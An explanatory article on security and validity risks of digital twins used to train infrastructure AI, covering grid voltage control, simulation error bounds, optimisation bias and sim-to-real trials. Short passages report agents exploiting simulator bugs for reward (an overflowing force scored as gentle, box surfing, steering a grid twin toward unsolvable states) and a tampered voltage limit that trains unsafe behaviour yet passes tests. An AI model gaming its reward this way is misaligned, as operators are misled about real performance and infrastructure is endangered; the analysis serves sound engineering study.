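# Security and validity risks of digital twins used to train and test infrastructure AI

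## What a digital twin is and how AI for infrastructure is trained and tested in one

A digital twin is a computer replica of a particular real system, such as a power grid, a water works or the cooling equipment of a data centre. Data from the real system update the replica at a stated frequency and level of detail. Engineers use twins to monitor equipment, predict failures, try out changes before making them, and train and test AI. Infrastructure AI is a learned system that advises on or controls power, water, transport, telecoms, buildings or data centres. In a twin, it can make its early mistakes on the replica instead of on the plant, which is the real physical system with its controllers.

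### What counts as a twin

The term "digital twin" came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, where it meant a very detailed simulation of an individual aircraft or spacecraft, running on that craft's own sensor readings and history. It has since spread to farms, hospitals and cities, and its meaning has become less precise. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) reports that several experts told its committee that no common definition exists.

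In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) came to the same view. They quote the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, which defined a twin as "a virtual representation of real-world entities and processes" that is "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". The Digital Twin Consortium (2024) had already revised that text, and its current *Digital Twin Definition* requires "synchronized interaction". An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), gives a third definition, based on data connections that let the physical and digital states converge.

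Definitions of a digital twin differ mostly in phrasing, but they disagree in substance on whether a twin must be able to act on the plant. The National Academies put two-way exchange at the centre of their definition, though a human may carry the decisions back. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, follow a stricter typology. A *digital model* has its data entered by hand, a *digital shadow* receives data automatically but cannot control anything, and only a *digital twin* both receives data and controls the plant automatically. They acknowledge that people routinely call shadows twins.

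For security, it is more useful to define "digital twin" broadly and use a separate term, "control link", for the dangerous part. A control link is a connection through which the twin, or software attached to it, can send commands to the plant. Such links are common in research on AI trained in twins. Of the 22 studies in the survey *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), 19 described a twin that both collected live data and controlled the physical system.

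Unlike a digital twin, an ordinary simulation model isn't tied to one plant. *RL2Grid* (2025), for instance, is a simulated environment that researchers built with European grid operators, using software from the French operator RTE. It lets researchers compare learning methods on standard tasks without tracking the state of any one network from hour to hour. A hardware test bench differs from a twin because it contains real relays or controllers, wired to simulated or scaled-down equipment. It can therefore reveal a slow chip or a faulty connection that would never show up in software, but it holds only a handful of devices, far fewer than the thousands in a grid.

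### One agent, from model to plant

In *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) built an agent to control voltage on the high-voltage network of Zhangjiagang, a city in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The network has 45 substations, five power plants with 12 generators, and around 100 transmission lines. The agent had to keep the voltage at every node (or "bus") between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value, avoid overloading any line, and reduce the energy that the lines lose as heat.

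**Building the model.** At the core of the twin is a power-flow program. Given what the generators produce and what customers draw, it computes the voltage at each bus and the flow on each line. The active power running from bus *i* to bus *j* is

Pᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼVᵢ² − VᵢVⱼ[gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

where V and θ are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, and g and b are electrical properties of the line between them. The program looks for voltages at which power in equals power out at every bus. Diao and colleagues used the same program as the operators in the control centre. The centre's energy management system supplied a fresh snapshot of the grid every five minutes, from a model of the whole province with 1,500 nodes and 420 generators.

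**Calibration and validation.** The snapshots update the V's and θ's but do not correct the g's and b's, which come from engineering records and may be wrong or old. Even a perfectly synchronised twin can therefore show the right voltages now and predict the wrong ones after the next switching operation. Calibration means adjusting such parameters until the twin's output matches measurements. Validation means checking the twin's predictions against measurements that were not used to calibrate it. A good match to the calibration data proves little, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any record. Diao and colleagues list data and model quality first among the difficulties they met.

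The agent is trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step it receives the *state*, which consists of the grid's voltages, phase angles and line flows. It then chooses an *action*, which is a voltage setpoint for each of the five power plants. The power-flow program calculates how the grid would respond, and a formula converts the result into a *reward*. In the Zhangjiagang project, any breach of a voltage or line limit gave a negative reward, with larger penalties for larger breaches. If everything stayed within limits and power losses fell, the agent received 50 points plus a bonus that grew with the reduction. If power losses rose by 2% or more, it lost 100 points.

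The rule that leads from state to action is the *policy*, in this case a neural network. Training adjusts the network so as to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number slightly below one (0.99 in this project), makes later rewards count for less. The particular algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for varied choices, so that the agent goes on exploring and does not settle on the first thing that works. Each round of practice starts from one snapshot and ends when the agent has cured every violation and cut losses by enough, when the program can find no solution, or when the agent runs out of tries.

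The designer of the reward formula chooses what the agent is trained to optimize. The formula in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) also penalizes the agent for operating devices, because switches wear out, but the Zhangjiagang formula has no such penalty.

**Testing.** Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that their agent provided valid controls for 99.41% of them and cut losses by about 3.6% on average. Of the 1,019 snapshots with a voltage violation, the agent eliminated the violation in 1,014 and reduced it in the other five.

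The numbers are good, but the way the team divided the data is a weakness. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and then set aside 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the copies were shuffled in with the originals, as the description suggests, then most of the test cases had a duplicate in the training set, and the test would be a poor measure of how the agent handles new conditions.

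The team installed a prototype in the provincial control centre in November 2019, where it took in live snapshots every five minutes and produced an answer in under 20 milliseconds. Engineers retrained and updated the agents twice a week. This is a harder trial than replaying old records because conditions on the live grid are not known in advance. The paper nonetheless describes its published results as numerical simulations. The power-flow program calculated what each action would have done, so the 99.41% is a pass rate in the twin.

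**Control of the plant.** The last step is to let the agent's commands reach the equipment. In 2020 a pilot was under way in one small zone, where RL agents were to switch capacitors and reactors, which raise or lower voltage. A later account of the same approach, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), adds a safeguard in which a power-flow program checks each proposed action against the latest state of the grid before anyone carries it out. This will catch many mistakes, but the checker is the same sort of program as the one that trained the agent. If both contain the same wrong line parameter, the check will approve the mistake that the parameter caused in training.

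### Why operators do not train on the grid itself

An agent of this kind begins by acting at random. Diao and colleagues' agent did badly on its first 150 snapshots, earning negative rewards, before it found a workable policy. On a live network supplying a city, at one command every five minutes, that would have meant twelve and a half hours of bad commands. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) identifies unsafe voltages and stress on devices as likely results of learning by exploration without an explicit safety mechanism.

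Time is another obstacle to training on a real grid. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a simulated 200-bus network for 10,000 practice rounds in about 25 minutes. The same number of rounds on a real grid would take nearly five weeks, at one five-minute step per round.

A digital twin lets engineers test an agent on the faults that matter most, which hardly ever happen. An operator wants to know what the agent will do when a heavily loaded line trips, or two lines at once, but won't trip them on a working grid to find out. Shi and colleagues, some of whom work for ISO New England, the operator of the grid in the north-eastern United States, instead trained an agent on 20 selected outages in a software model of the New England network. They then tested it on ten others, over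 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected the voltage violations in one step in every new case. Engineers can also repeat the identical fault in a twin with a different agent, which they can't do on the real grid.

These are strong reasons to train in a twin but much weaker reasons to trust the result, because the faults that nobody can stage on the grid also have the fewest measurements to validate the twin against.

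### Fidelity and validity

A more detailed twin is sometimes the remedy, but detail and trustworthiness are different properties. *Fidelity* is how closely and in how much detail the twin as a whole reproduces the plant. *Validity* is whether results from the twin support a stated conclusion about the plant under stated conditions, so it depends on the question being asked as well as on the twin. Both the National Academies and the ISO/IEC standard define validation by reference to an intended use, and the National Academies similarly ask that a twin be "fit for purpose".

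The Jiangsu model is detailed, down to individual circuit breakers, but it cannot show whether power swings between generators will die away or grow after the agent moves the five setpoints. Its power-flow equations describe a grid that has settled, and the swings happen before then, so even ten times as many nodes would not help.

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compared agents trained only to prevent overloaded lines with agents trained to damp swings as well. With the first kind, damping depended mainly on random changes in load and hardly at all on the agent's actions. The second kind achieved markedly better damping by adjusting voltage setpoints. The Zhangjiagang agent also adjusts voltage setpoints, but it learned to do so in a simulator that does not model swings.

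A crude twin, however, can be good enough. Shi and colleagues deliberately added random errors of up to ±20% to the impedance of every line (the property from which g and b derive) in the model used to train some of their agents, then tested those agents on the accurate model. The agents still brought voltages back within limits, usually at the first attempt, but were less effective at reducing energy losses. The inaccurate model was therefore valid for training an agent to correct voltages, but less valid for training one to save energy. Although the paper's title mentions real-world power systems, the accurate model stood in for the real grid in this experiment. The inaccurate model also had every line in the right place. An agent that can handle impedance errors may still fail if its training model omits a line or a protective relay.

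### Right enough, and secure

Anyone deciding whether such an agent may control a grid therefore needs to know whether the twin is accurate enough for that decision. They also need to know who can read the twin, who can alter it, and what an intruder could reach through it. Power engineers usually assess the twin's accuracy, while security staff, often in a different department, assess its security.

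Security and validity overlap because a twin that has been tampered with is also inaccurate. In *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) point out that manipulating data anywhere from sensor to storage can make the twin less faithful to the physical system. The National Academies describe an attacker who interferes with the plant while feeding its twin false data, and Voas and colleagues list tampering and counterfeiting among the reasons to distrust a twin.

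In the voltage example, someone with access to the twin's files could attack it just by changing the upper voltage limit from 1.07 to 1.12. The reward formula would then treat 1.10 as a success, so the agent would learn to run the network's voltage too high and would still pass its test. If the program that screens the agent's commands reads the same file, those commands would pass the screen too. A typing error would have the same effect, and nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether the change was deliberate.

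Shi and colleagues scattered errors at random over the lines, and the agents coped with them. An attacker who understands the grid would instead choose the one line or limit where an error does the most harm, and a test with random errors gives little idea of how the agents would perform in that case.

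## Theory: how errors in the twin become errors in the trained AI

At every step of training, the twin gives the agent a reward and a next state. A wrong voltage limit can make the reward wrong, and an out-of-date line impedance can make the next state wrong. The *simulation lemma* uses the sizes of these two errors to bound the difference between a policy's score in the twin and its score on the plant. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study how agents should explore.

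### The simulation lemma

Suppose the same policy runs on the plant and in the twin. Its *value* on the plant, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s. A hat marks quantities in the twin, so V̂(s) is the policy's value there. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, no value can exceed Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1 − γ).

The reward error, εR, is the largest difference between the twin's reward and the plant's for any state and action. The transition error, εP, is the largest *L1 distance* between the twin's next-state probabilities and the plant's for any state and action. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each possible next state. An εP of 0.01 means that the twin misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability, because misplaced probability is counted twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.

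The derivation rests on one fact: a policy's value is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of wherever it lands next.

1. Write that fact down for both systems, with Σ for a sum over all possible next states: V = R + γΣPV on the plant, and V̂ = R̂ + γΣP̂V̂ in the twin.
2. Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γΣP̂V. This changes nothing, but it sorts the gap into three parts: V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γΣ(P − P̂)V + γΣP̂(V − V̂).
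3. The first part is at most εR.
4. For the second part, note that P and P̂ each sum to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V leaves the sum unchanged. Choose the midpoint of the possible values, Rmax/(2(1 − γ)). No V lies further from the midpoint than that same amount, so the second part is at most γ·εP·Rmax/(2(1 − γ)).
5. The third part is an average of value gaps at the next step. If Δ is the largest gap in any state, this part is at most γΔ.
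6. Together, Δ ≤ εR + γ·εP·Rmax/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ. Move γΔ to the left and divide by 1 − γ.

The result is the lemma:

|V − V̂| ≤ εR/(1 − γ) + γ·εP·Rmax/(2(1 − γ)²)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this proof for rewards between 0 and 1, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the version with Rmax.

For example, γ could be 0.99, as in the Zhangjiagang project, with Rmax = 1, a perfect reward formula (εR = 0) and εP = 0.01, which means the twin misplaces half of 1% of the probability. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, and the highest possible value is 100. The lemma therefore guarantees only that a policy that scores 90 in this twin is worth at least 40.5 on the plant.

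The factor 1 − γ appears squared because a wrong prediction can occur at any step and each one can affect all the rewards after it. An agent that looks further ahead is therefore far more exposed to the same error, as these figures for εR = 0 and εP = 0.01 show:

| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Lemma's bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
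| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A bound of 4,995 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1,000 is useless. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the recursion in the proof, which lets the twin misplace a fresh εP at every step, even after all the probability has already gone astray. They instead tracked how much probability the two systems still share. At least 1 − εP/2 of it survives each step, so in the example at least 61% remains after 100 steps. For Rmax = 1, their bound is

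1/(1 − γ) − (1 − εR)/(1 − γ(1 − εP/2))

which gives the last column of the table. Nobody can improve on it, because they also constructed a pair of systems that reaches it.

Each system in that pair has a working state, which earns 1 per step, and a failed state, which earns nothing and is permanent. In one system the working state never fails, so its value is 100. In the other it fails with probability 0.5% per step, so its value is 66.9. If the first system is the twin and the second is the plant, the worst case is a twin that omits a single failure mode. At one step every five minutes, such a plant would run for about 17 hours on average before it failed.

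The limit on the loss doubles when engineers use the twin to choose a policy as well as to score one, because the twin may score the truly best policy too low and the chosen one too high, each by as much as the original limit.

### Why most gaps are smaller

The lemma assumes that the largest error found anywhere occurs everywhere, always in the most harmful direction. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead expresses the gap exactly, as an average of signed errors over the states the policy visits. A transition error counts only to the extent that it affects later rewards. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and the gap is unaffected by errors in states the policy never visits or by confusion between two equally good next states.

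Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of the room but a perfect simulator for any task that doesn't involve the television.

L1 distance can also score a near miss as badly as a large error. Suppose a voltage will settle at 1.0300 on the plant and the twin predicts 1.0301. If neither system has any randomness, their outcome distributions do not overlap, and the L1 distance takes its maximum value of 2, just as if the twin had predicted a blackout. For deterministic systems that respond smoothly, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures the size of the miss, and the bound on the gap then grows in proportion to that size.

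This version holds only if γ·Lf·(1 + Lπ) is below 1. Lf limits how much the next state changes when the current state or action changes, and Lπ limits how much the policy's action changes when the state changes. After discounting, a small difference between the twin and the plant must therefore shrink at each step. Equipment that settles after a disturbance may meet the condition. A protective relay does not, because a tiny difference in electric current can determine whether it disconnects a line.

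There is therefore good reason to expect agents to tolerate many scattered errors, as Shi and colleagues' agents did with errors in line impedances, but that tolerance is much harder to quantify for a given plant. Engineers can measure a twin's error only under conditions that the plant's records cover, and a new policy may take the plant into other conditions. Dann and colleagues measure this mismatch with a coverage constant, κ. For each situation, they compare how often the policy visits it with how often it appears in the data, and κ is the largest of these ratios. The guarantee weakens as κ grows, and there is no guarantee if the policy visits situations that are missing from the records. For example, if a situation makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps and the policy spends one step in 100 there, κ is at least 100 and the guarantee is at least 100 times weaker than with perfect coverage.

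### Optimisation bias

The twin's errors tend to cancel out when a policy is chosen without regard to them. But training chooses policies by their scores in the twin, so it rewards a high score equally whether the policy is good or the twin is wrong in its favour.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose 100 policies are all worth exactly 50 on the real plant, and the twin scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score will be close to 50, but the engineer keeps the policy with the highest score, which is almost certainly too high.

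*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected largest of n such errors as approximately (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. With n = 100 this is 2.50, so the winning policy scores about 52.5 although its true value is still 50. The excess would be about 1.5 with ten policies and about 4.9 with a million. Real training compares many policies, but neighbouring ones share much of their error, so there are fewer independent draws than policies.

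In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the excess the *simulation optimisation bias*. They prove that it is never negative when the individual scores are unbiased. The top score is always at least as high as the truly best policy's score. Because that policy's score averages out at its true value over many repetitions, the top score must average at least that much.

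When the policies differ in quality, the winner is usually better than the rest, but by less than it appears. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the overestimate from the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality. If true values among the 100 policies also vary with a standard deviation of 1, that share is one half. The winner then appears about 3.5 better than the average policy but is actually about 1.8 better.

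In the standard demonstration of the optimiser's curse, Smith and Winkler simulated the same effect with three options. When the true values were equal, the expected disappointment was 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It shrank as the values moved apart, because the choice then depended more on true value and less on error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) explains that an error in their simulation model had made the published figures fall far too fast. At a separation of 1, the disappointment was 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed.

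So far, the twin's errors have only made the reported score inaccurate. They can also lead the engineer to choose a worse policy when the twin is less reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose 50 cautious policies keep to well-recorded conditions, are worth 50 on the plant, and have scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 50 drive the plant into conditions that nobody has measured. They are worth only 49, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 50.2 among the cautious policies and about 51.2 among the others. The engineer will usually install a worse policy because the twin scores it less accurately.

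Running more tests in the same twin does not fix this, because every run contains the same error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) compared several prediction models, each used to choose a policy and then estimate its benefit. All of them overestimated the benefit, one type by an extreme amount. Refitting the models on resampled data reduced the bias for two of the three types but not for the third. Better options are to check the results in a second twin that other people built from different data, or to shrink each score towards a prior estimate before comparing them. Shrinking the scores works only if someone knows roughly how large the errors are.

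### When the error is a bug

A simulator bug is especially easy for an optimiser to exploit, because the error is large and the agent can return to it at will. The bug may also barely lower the twin's average accuracy. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at a single transition that an agent learns to visit repeatedly.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-known cases. In the 1990s, the engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design a controller for the cable that catches a landing plane. The search soon found solutions with almost perfect scores. They applied a force so large that it overflowed the program's number format and was recorded as zero, so the scoring formula rated the stop as very gentle.

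In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2019, simulated seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not its feet were on the ground, an error in the physics that no one had thought to look for.

A power-flow twin has similar weaknesses. For some settings, the program finds no solution. If the reward formula counted a missing solution as "no violations", an agent could earn the full reward by steering the simulated grid towards states that the program cannot solve. In some of those states, the real grid would collapse.

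In 2026 Dann and colleagues tested the problem on simulators that a neural network had learned from data. Their "real" environments were themselves simulated, so they could measure every failure safely. They used a standard method to gather a million steps of data in each environment and fit a simulator to them, then trained a new policy in that simulator alone. In three of four tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a jointed arm), the policy achieved nothing useful in the original environment. The experiment does not show whether the policies exploited the simulators' errors in ways that look deliberate or the simulators were simply inaccurate where data was missing, but the outcome for the plant would be the same in either case.

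Their remedy is to train a second agent whose reward is the simulator's prediction error. This agent seeks out situations where the simulator is wrong, and the data it collects there go into the next version. Policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible score in all four tasks. In a separate test of prediction accuracy on a pendulum, the approach cut the error in sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076. An engineer judging by average error alone would therefore have kept the simulator that was less accurate in the sensitive regions.

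This remedy has a drawback for infrastructure, because the error-seeking agent must act in the real environment to find out where the twin is wrong, and operators use twins partly to avoid such experiments.

### Training against a set of plants

Operators never know a plant's parameters exactly, so most other remedies replace the single twin with a set of possible ones. They differ in what they ask of a policy across the set. Suppose two policies achieve these values in three candidate models:

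| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 95 | 40 | 76.7 | 40 |
| Policy B | 75 | 75 | 70 | 73.3 | 70 |

*Domain randomisation* draws new values for the uncertain parameters in each practice round and selects the policy with the best average result, which is Policy A. *Robust optimisation* selects the policy with the best result in its worst model, which is Policy B.

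*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses an ideal form of domain randomisation, in which training finds the policy with the best average performance over M models. Over a run of H steps on the real system, this policy's shortfall from the best policy for that system grows no faster than D√(M³H·log(MH)), where D is an upper limit on the average time a suitable policy needs to get from any state to any other. Quadrupling the length of the run roughly doubles this limit on the total shortfall, so the limit on the average loss per step roughly halves. The paper also proves that no policy can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of √(DMH).

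The policy needs a memory for this because it must infer which model it is in from how the system has responded so far, for instance from voltages that moved less than expected when it changed a setpoint. The Zhangjiagang agent chooses its action from the current snapshot, so it has no record of earlier responses.

Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is in the set and that no state is irreversible. They show that without the second assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the run, which is the worst possible rate. Infrastructure does have irreversible states, such as a burnt-out transformer that no command can restore, so the guarantee is weakest for the accidents that operators most want to rule out.

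Optimising average performance across models also gives a weaker guarantee for any particular plant. Suppose some policy falls short by at most C in each of the M models. The randomised policy does at least as well on average, so its shortfalls add up to at most M × C. If the whole shortfall occurs in the one model that matches the plant, the policy could fall short there by as much as M × C.

Widening the range as a precaution also weakens the guarantee. When parameters vary continuously, the guarantee's main term is inversely proportional to the chance of drawing a model close to the real plant. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters makes a close match about a thousand times less likely.

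*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) therefore fits the range of simulator parameters to records from the real system. It proves that the fitted range converges to the true parameters as the data grow, provided that the true system belongs to the simulator family and the data are sufficient to distinguish the family's members. Grid records may fail the second condition, since records of a line that has always been lightly loaded contain little information about how it behaves under stress. If the first condition fails, calibration will distort the available parameters to compensate for whatever the simulator omits, and the fit may still look excellent.

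Some evidence from practice is encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that policies trained over a range of operating conditions degrade more gracefully than classical controllers when the system itself degrades.

Muratore and colleagues add a test for whether the randomised training has gone far enough. They train a candidate policy, draw a new set of random simulators, and train a second policy on those. If the second policy performs much better than the candidate on the new simulators, the candidate has overfitted to its training simulators, and they continue with more. The bias toward the training simulators shrinks on average as their number grows, but this assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

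**Robust optimisation.** If the plant is in the set, a policy's value on the plant is at least its value in the worst model of the set. This guarantee holds for every policy at once, so optimisation bias cannot undermine it. For example, policy B is worth at least 70 on any of the three plants in the table, however long the search that found it.

In exchange, the operator accepts worse performance in all the more likely models, and someone has to define the set of models beforehand. Dann and colleagues note that no such set is available for a simulator learned from data. A narrow set gives a strong guarantee, but the real plant may fall outside it. If the set is very wide, there may be no policy with an acceptable worst case.

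An *ensemble* is a group of models that engineers fit separately to the data. Where the models disagree, the twin is probably unreliable, so training can penalise the agent for entering those situations. A related method, *pessimism*, penalises actions that depart from the recorded data. This keeps the agent close to what human operators have already done, so it helps little if the records contain no good response to a rare fault.

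Disagreement between models is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. In Arbuzov's analysis of human judges and juries of language models, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. By analogy, a dozen twins built from the same engineering records would all contain the same errors from those records, so comparing the twins would not reveal them.

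Ensembles and pessimism can flag unfamiliar conditions, but the formal guarantees for training over a set of models hold only if the set includes the plant. Varying line impedances, for instance, does not add a relay that the model lacks, so the plant can remain outside the set. A policy may then pass in every model and fail on the plant. Further simulation cannot expose the problem because every new test case comes from the same set. An intruder who alters the file from which engineers generate the variants could shift the whole set away from the plant, and only measurements from the plant can reveal the shift.

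## Transfer experiments: agents trained in simulation and measured on real equipment

The most direct way to measure transfer is to run the same trained policy in the simulator and on the equipment, then compare the two scores. Researchers have seldom done this for infrastructure. Much of the work on traffic signals uses a second simulator as the "real world". Heating trials use real houses, but the simulated and real scores are often recorded under different weather conditions.

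### Defining and estimating the gap

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the policy's score in the simulator and ψᵣ its score on the real system. Both sides must use the same measure, calculated in the same way. If the measure is a cost, such as travel time, researchers reverse the subtraction so that a positive gap still means the policy did worse in reality.

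The simulation lemma covers errors in the reward and in the next state. Da and colleagues add two sources of error between the agent and the system. Real sensor readings are noisier and less complete than simulated ones (the *observation gap*), and real equipment carries out commands late or only approximately (the *action gap*).

A simulation can differ greatly from the real equipment without causing a large difference in an agent's scores. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls the difference between the environments the reality gap and the difference in scores the performance gap. It notes that a simulation can't copy the real dynamics perfectly and doesn't need to, because a robust policy can tolerate the differences. A small performance gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, though, since a policy that scores 10 out of 100 in both environments has a gap of zero.

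An operator will therefore also want to know how much better another policy could have done on the plant. That depends on B, the unknown score of the best possible policy there. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the best real value formally but notes that approximating the best policy from real data alone is often impractical. However, B must be at least as high as the score of any policy that has run on the plant, so researchers compare the transferred policy with whatever alternative they have, such as the existing controller, a human operator or an agent trained on the equipment itself. If the alternative scores 70 and the transferred policy scores 60, the transferred policy falls short of the best by at least 10.

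The gap then splits in two:

ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π) = [ψₛ(π) − B] + [B − ψᵣ(π)]

The first bracket is the part of the simulated score that no policy could have achieved on the plant. The second is what a better policy could still gain there. Finding a stronger rival policy raises the estimate of B, which shrinks the first bracket and enlarges the second by the same amount.

### A video game on real hardware

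The clearest paired measurement comes from *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026), which uses a test rig for the "autonomous internet of things" (AIoT), meaning networks of sensors and actuators controlled by AI. The agent plays the Atari game Breakout, which serves as a cheap, harmless stand-in for a building or a grid. One computer runs the game. A second reads the screen through a camera and controls the game through an electronic keyboard emulator that holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists. The rig costs less than $400, excluding the two computers.

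The team trained three agents with the same algorithm for 10 million steps each. One learned in the ordinary game simulator. Another saw the game through the camera, but the game still paused until it had chosen a move. The last used the full rig, on which the game runs on whether or not the agent is ready. Each test lasted 100 games, and the team converted the results to a human-normalised score:

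(agent's score − random play) / (average human's score − random play)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and an average human scores 1. The figures below are averages over the middle half of the games by score, so a few extreme results don't dominate them.

| Agent trained in | Tested in simulation | Tested with camera only | Tested on full rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
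| Camera set-up | – | 0.65 | – |
| Full rig | – | – | 0.49 |

The simulation-trained agent's score fell from 11.61 to 0.02, on a scale where random play scores 0 and average human play scores 1. Zhou and colleagues call this a 1160% degradation because they express the difference, 11.6, as a percentage of human level. Relative to the agent's own simulated score, the fall is 99.8%. If average humans were twice as far above random play, the same fall would be reported as 580%.

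The score still fell to 0.01 in the camera-only set-up, where the game waits for the agent, so timing was not needed to cause the drop. The camera picture is slightly blurred, dim and distorted, in ways that would hardly trouble a human player. The other two agents were trained on camera images, but this did not make them robust. When the team moved the cropped image by five pixels, both agents' scores dropped to 0.02.

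Training directly on the full rig produced a score of 0.49, or about 49% of human level. If we use 0.49 for B, the gap of 11.6 splits into about 11.1 that no tested agent achieved on the hardware and about 0.5 that the simulation-trained agent lost by training in simulation instead of on the rig. The 0.5 is a minimum, because a better algorithm might well exceed 0.49.

The 10 million steps took 19.1 days on the rig and 0.3 days in simulation. At the Zhangjiagang project's pace of one step every five minutes, they would take 95 years.

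The collapse is best read as a warning about unprepared transfer, and it is a poor guide to how large the gap would be on a power grid. The experiment used one game and one trained agent per set-up, so its 100 games show how consistently that agent plays but not how a second training run would turn out. The team also made no attempt to prepare the simulation-trained agent for the camera. A voltage agent reads labelled measurements instead of pixels, so it has no exact counterpart to a shifted picture. The closest might be a sensor that someone has replaced or rescaled without giving the agent that information.

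### Heating and cooling

Buildings respond slowly and tolerate control errors, so they are well suited to field trials. Yet *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the RL studies had been tested in a real building.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these trials, in an occupied three-storey house in Madrid. Every half-hour, the agent sets the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opens or closes the heating valves for each zone of the house. It learned on a digital twin of the house in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator.

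In a simulated heating season from November to March, most of the discomfort was in one bedroom, which fell as much as 2 °C below its comfort limit in the coldest months. In the real house, between 24 March and 5 April 2026, the team recorded only brief peaks, less than 1 °C above the upper limit, in one zone.

On these figures the agent did better in reality than in the twin, but the two tests were run in very different weather. The agent had trouble with cold in simulation, while the real trial covered thirteen mild, sunny days. When rooms became too warm, the sun was heating them and their valves were already shut, as they would have been under an ordinary thermostat. The trial shows that the agent could run a real heating system for two weeks without making clearly bad decisions, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would perform in January.

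Manjavacas and colleagues stress that they deployed the agent without any fine-tuning on the house. That is accurate as far as the policy goes. The house's data nevertheless got into the training, because the team went back and changed the simulator:

- Two quantities that the agent had used in simulation, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of water returning to the heat pump, had no sensor in the house. The team removed them and retrained.
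- Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed substantially from the weather file, so the team changed the random process that generated them.
- Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open. The team had to extend the building model so that moisture could spread between rooms.

Randomising wall insulation could not have covered an error like the shower. The error mattered especially to this agent because humidity was among the inputs that most influenced its decisions.

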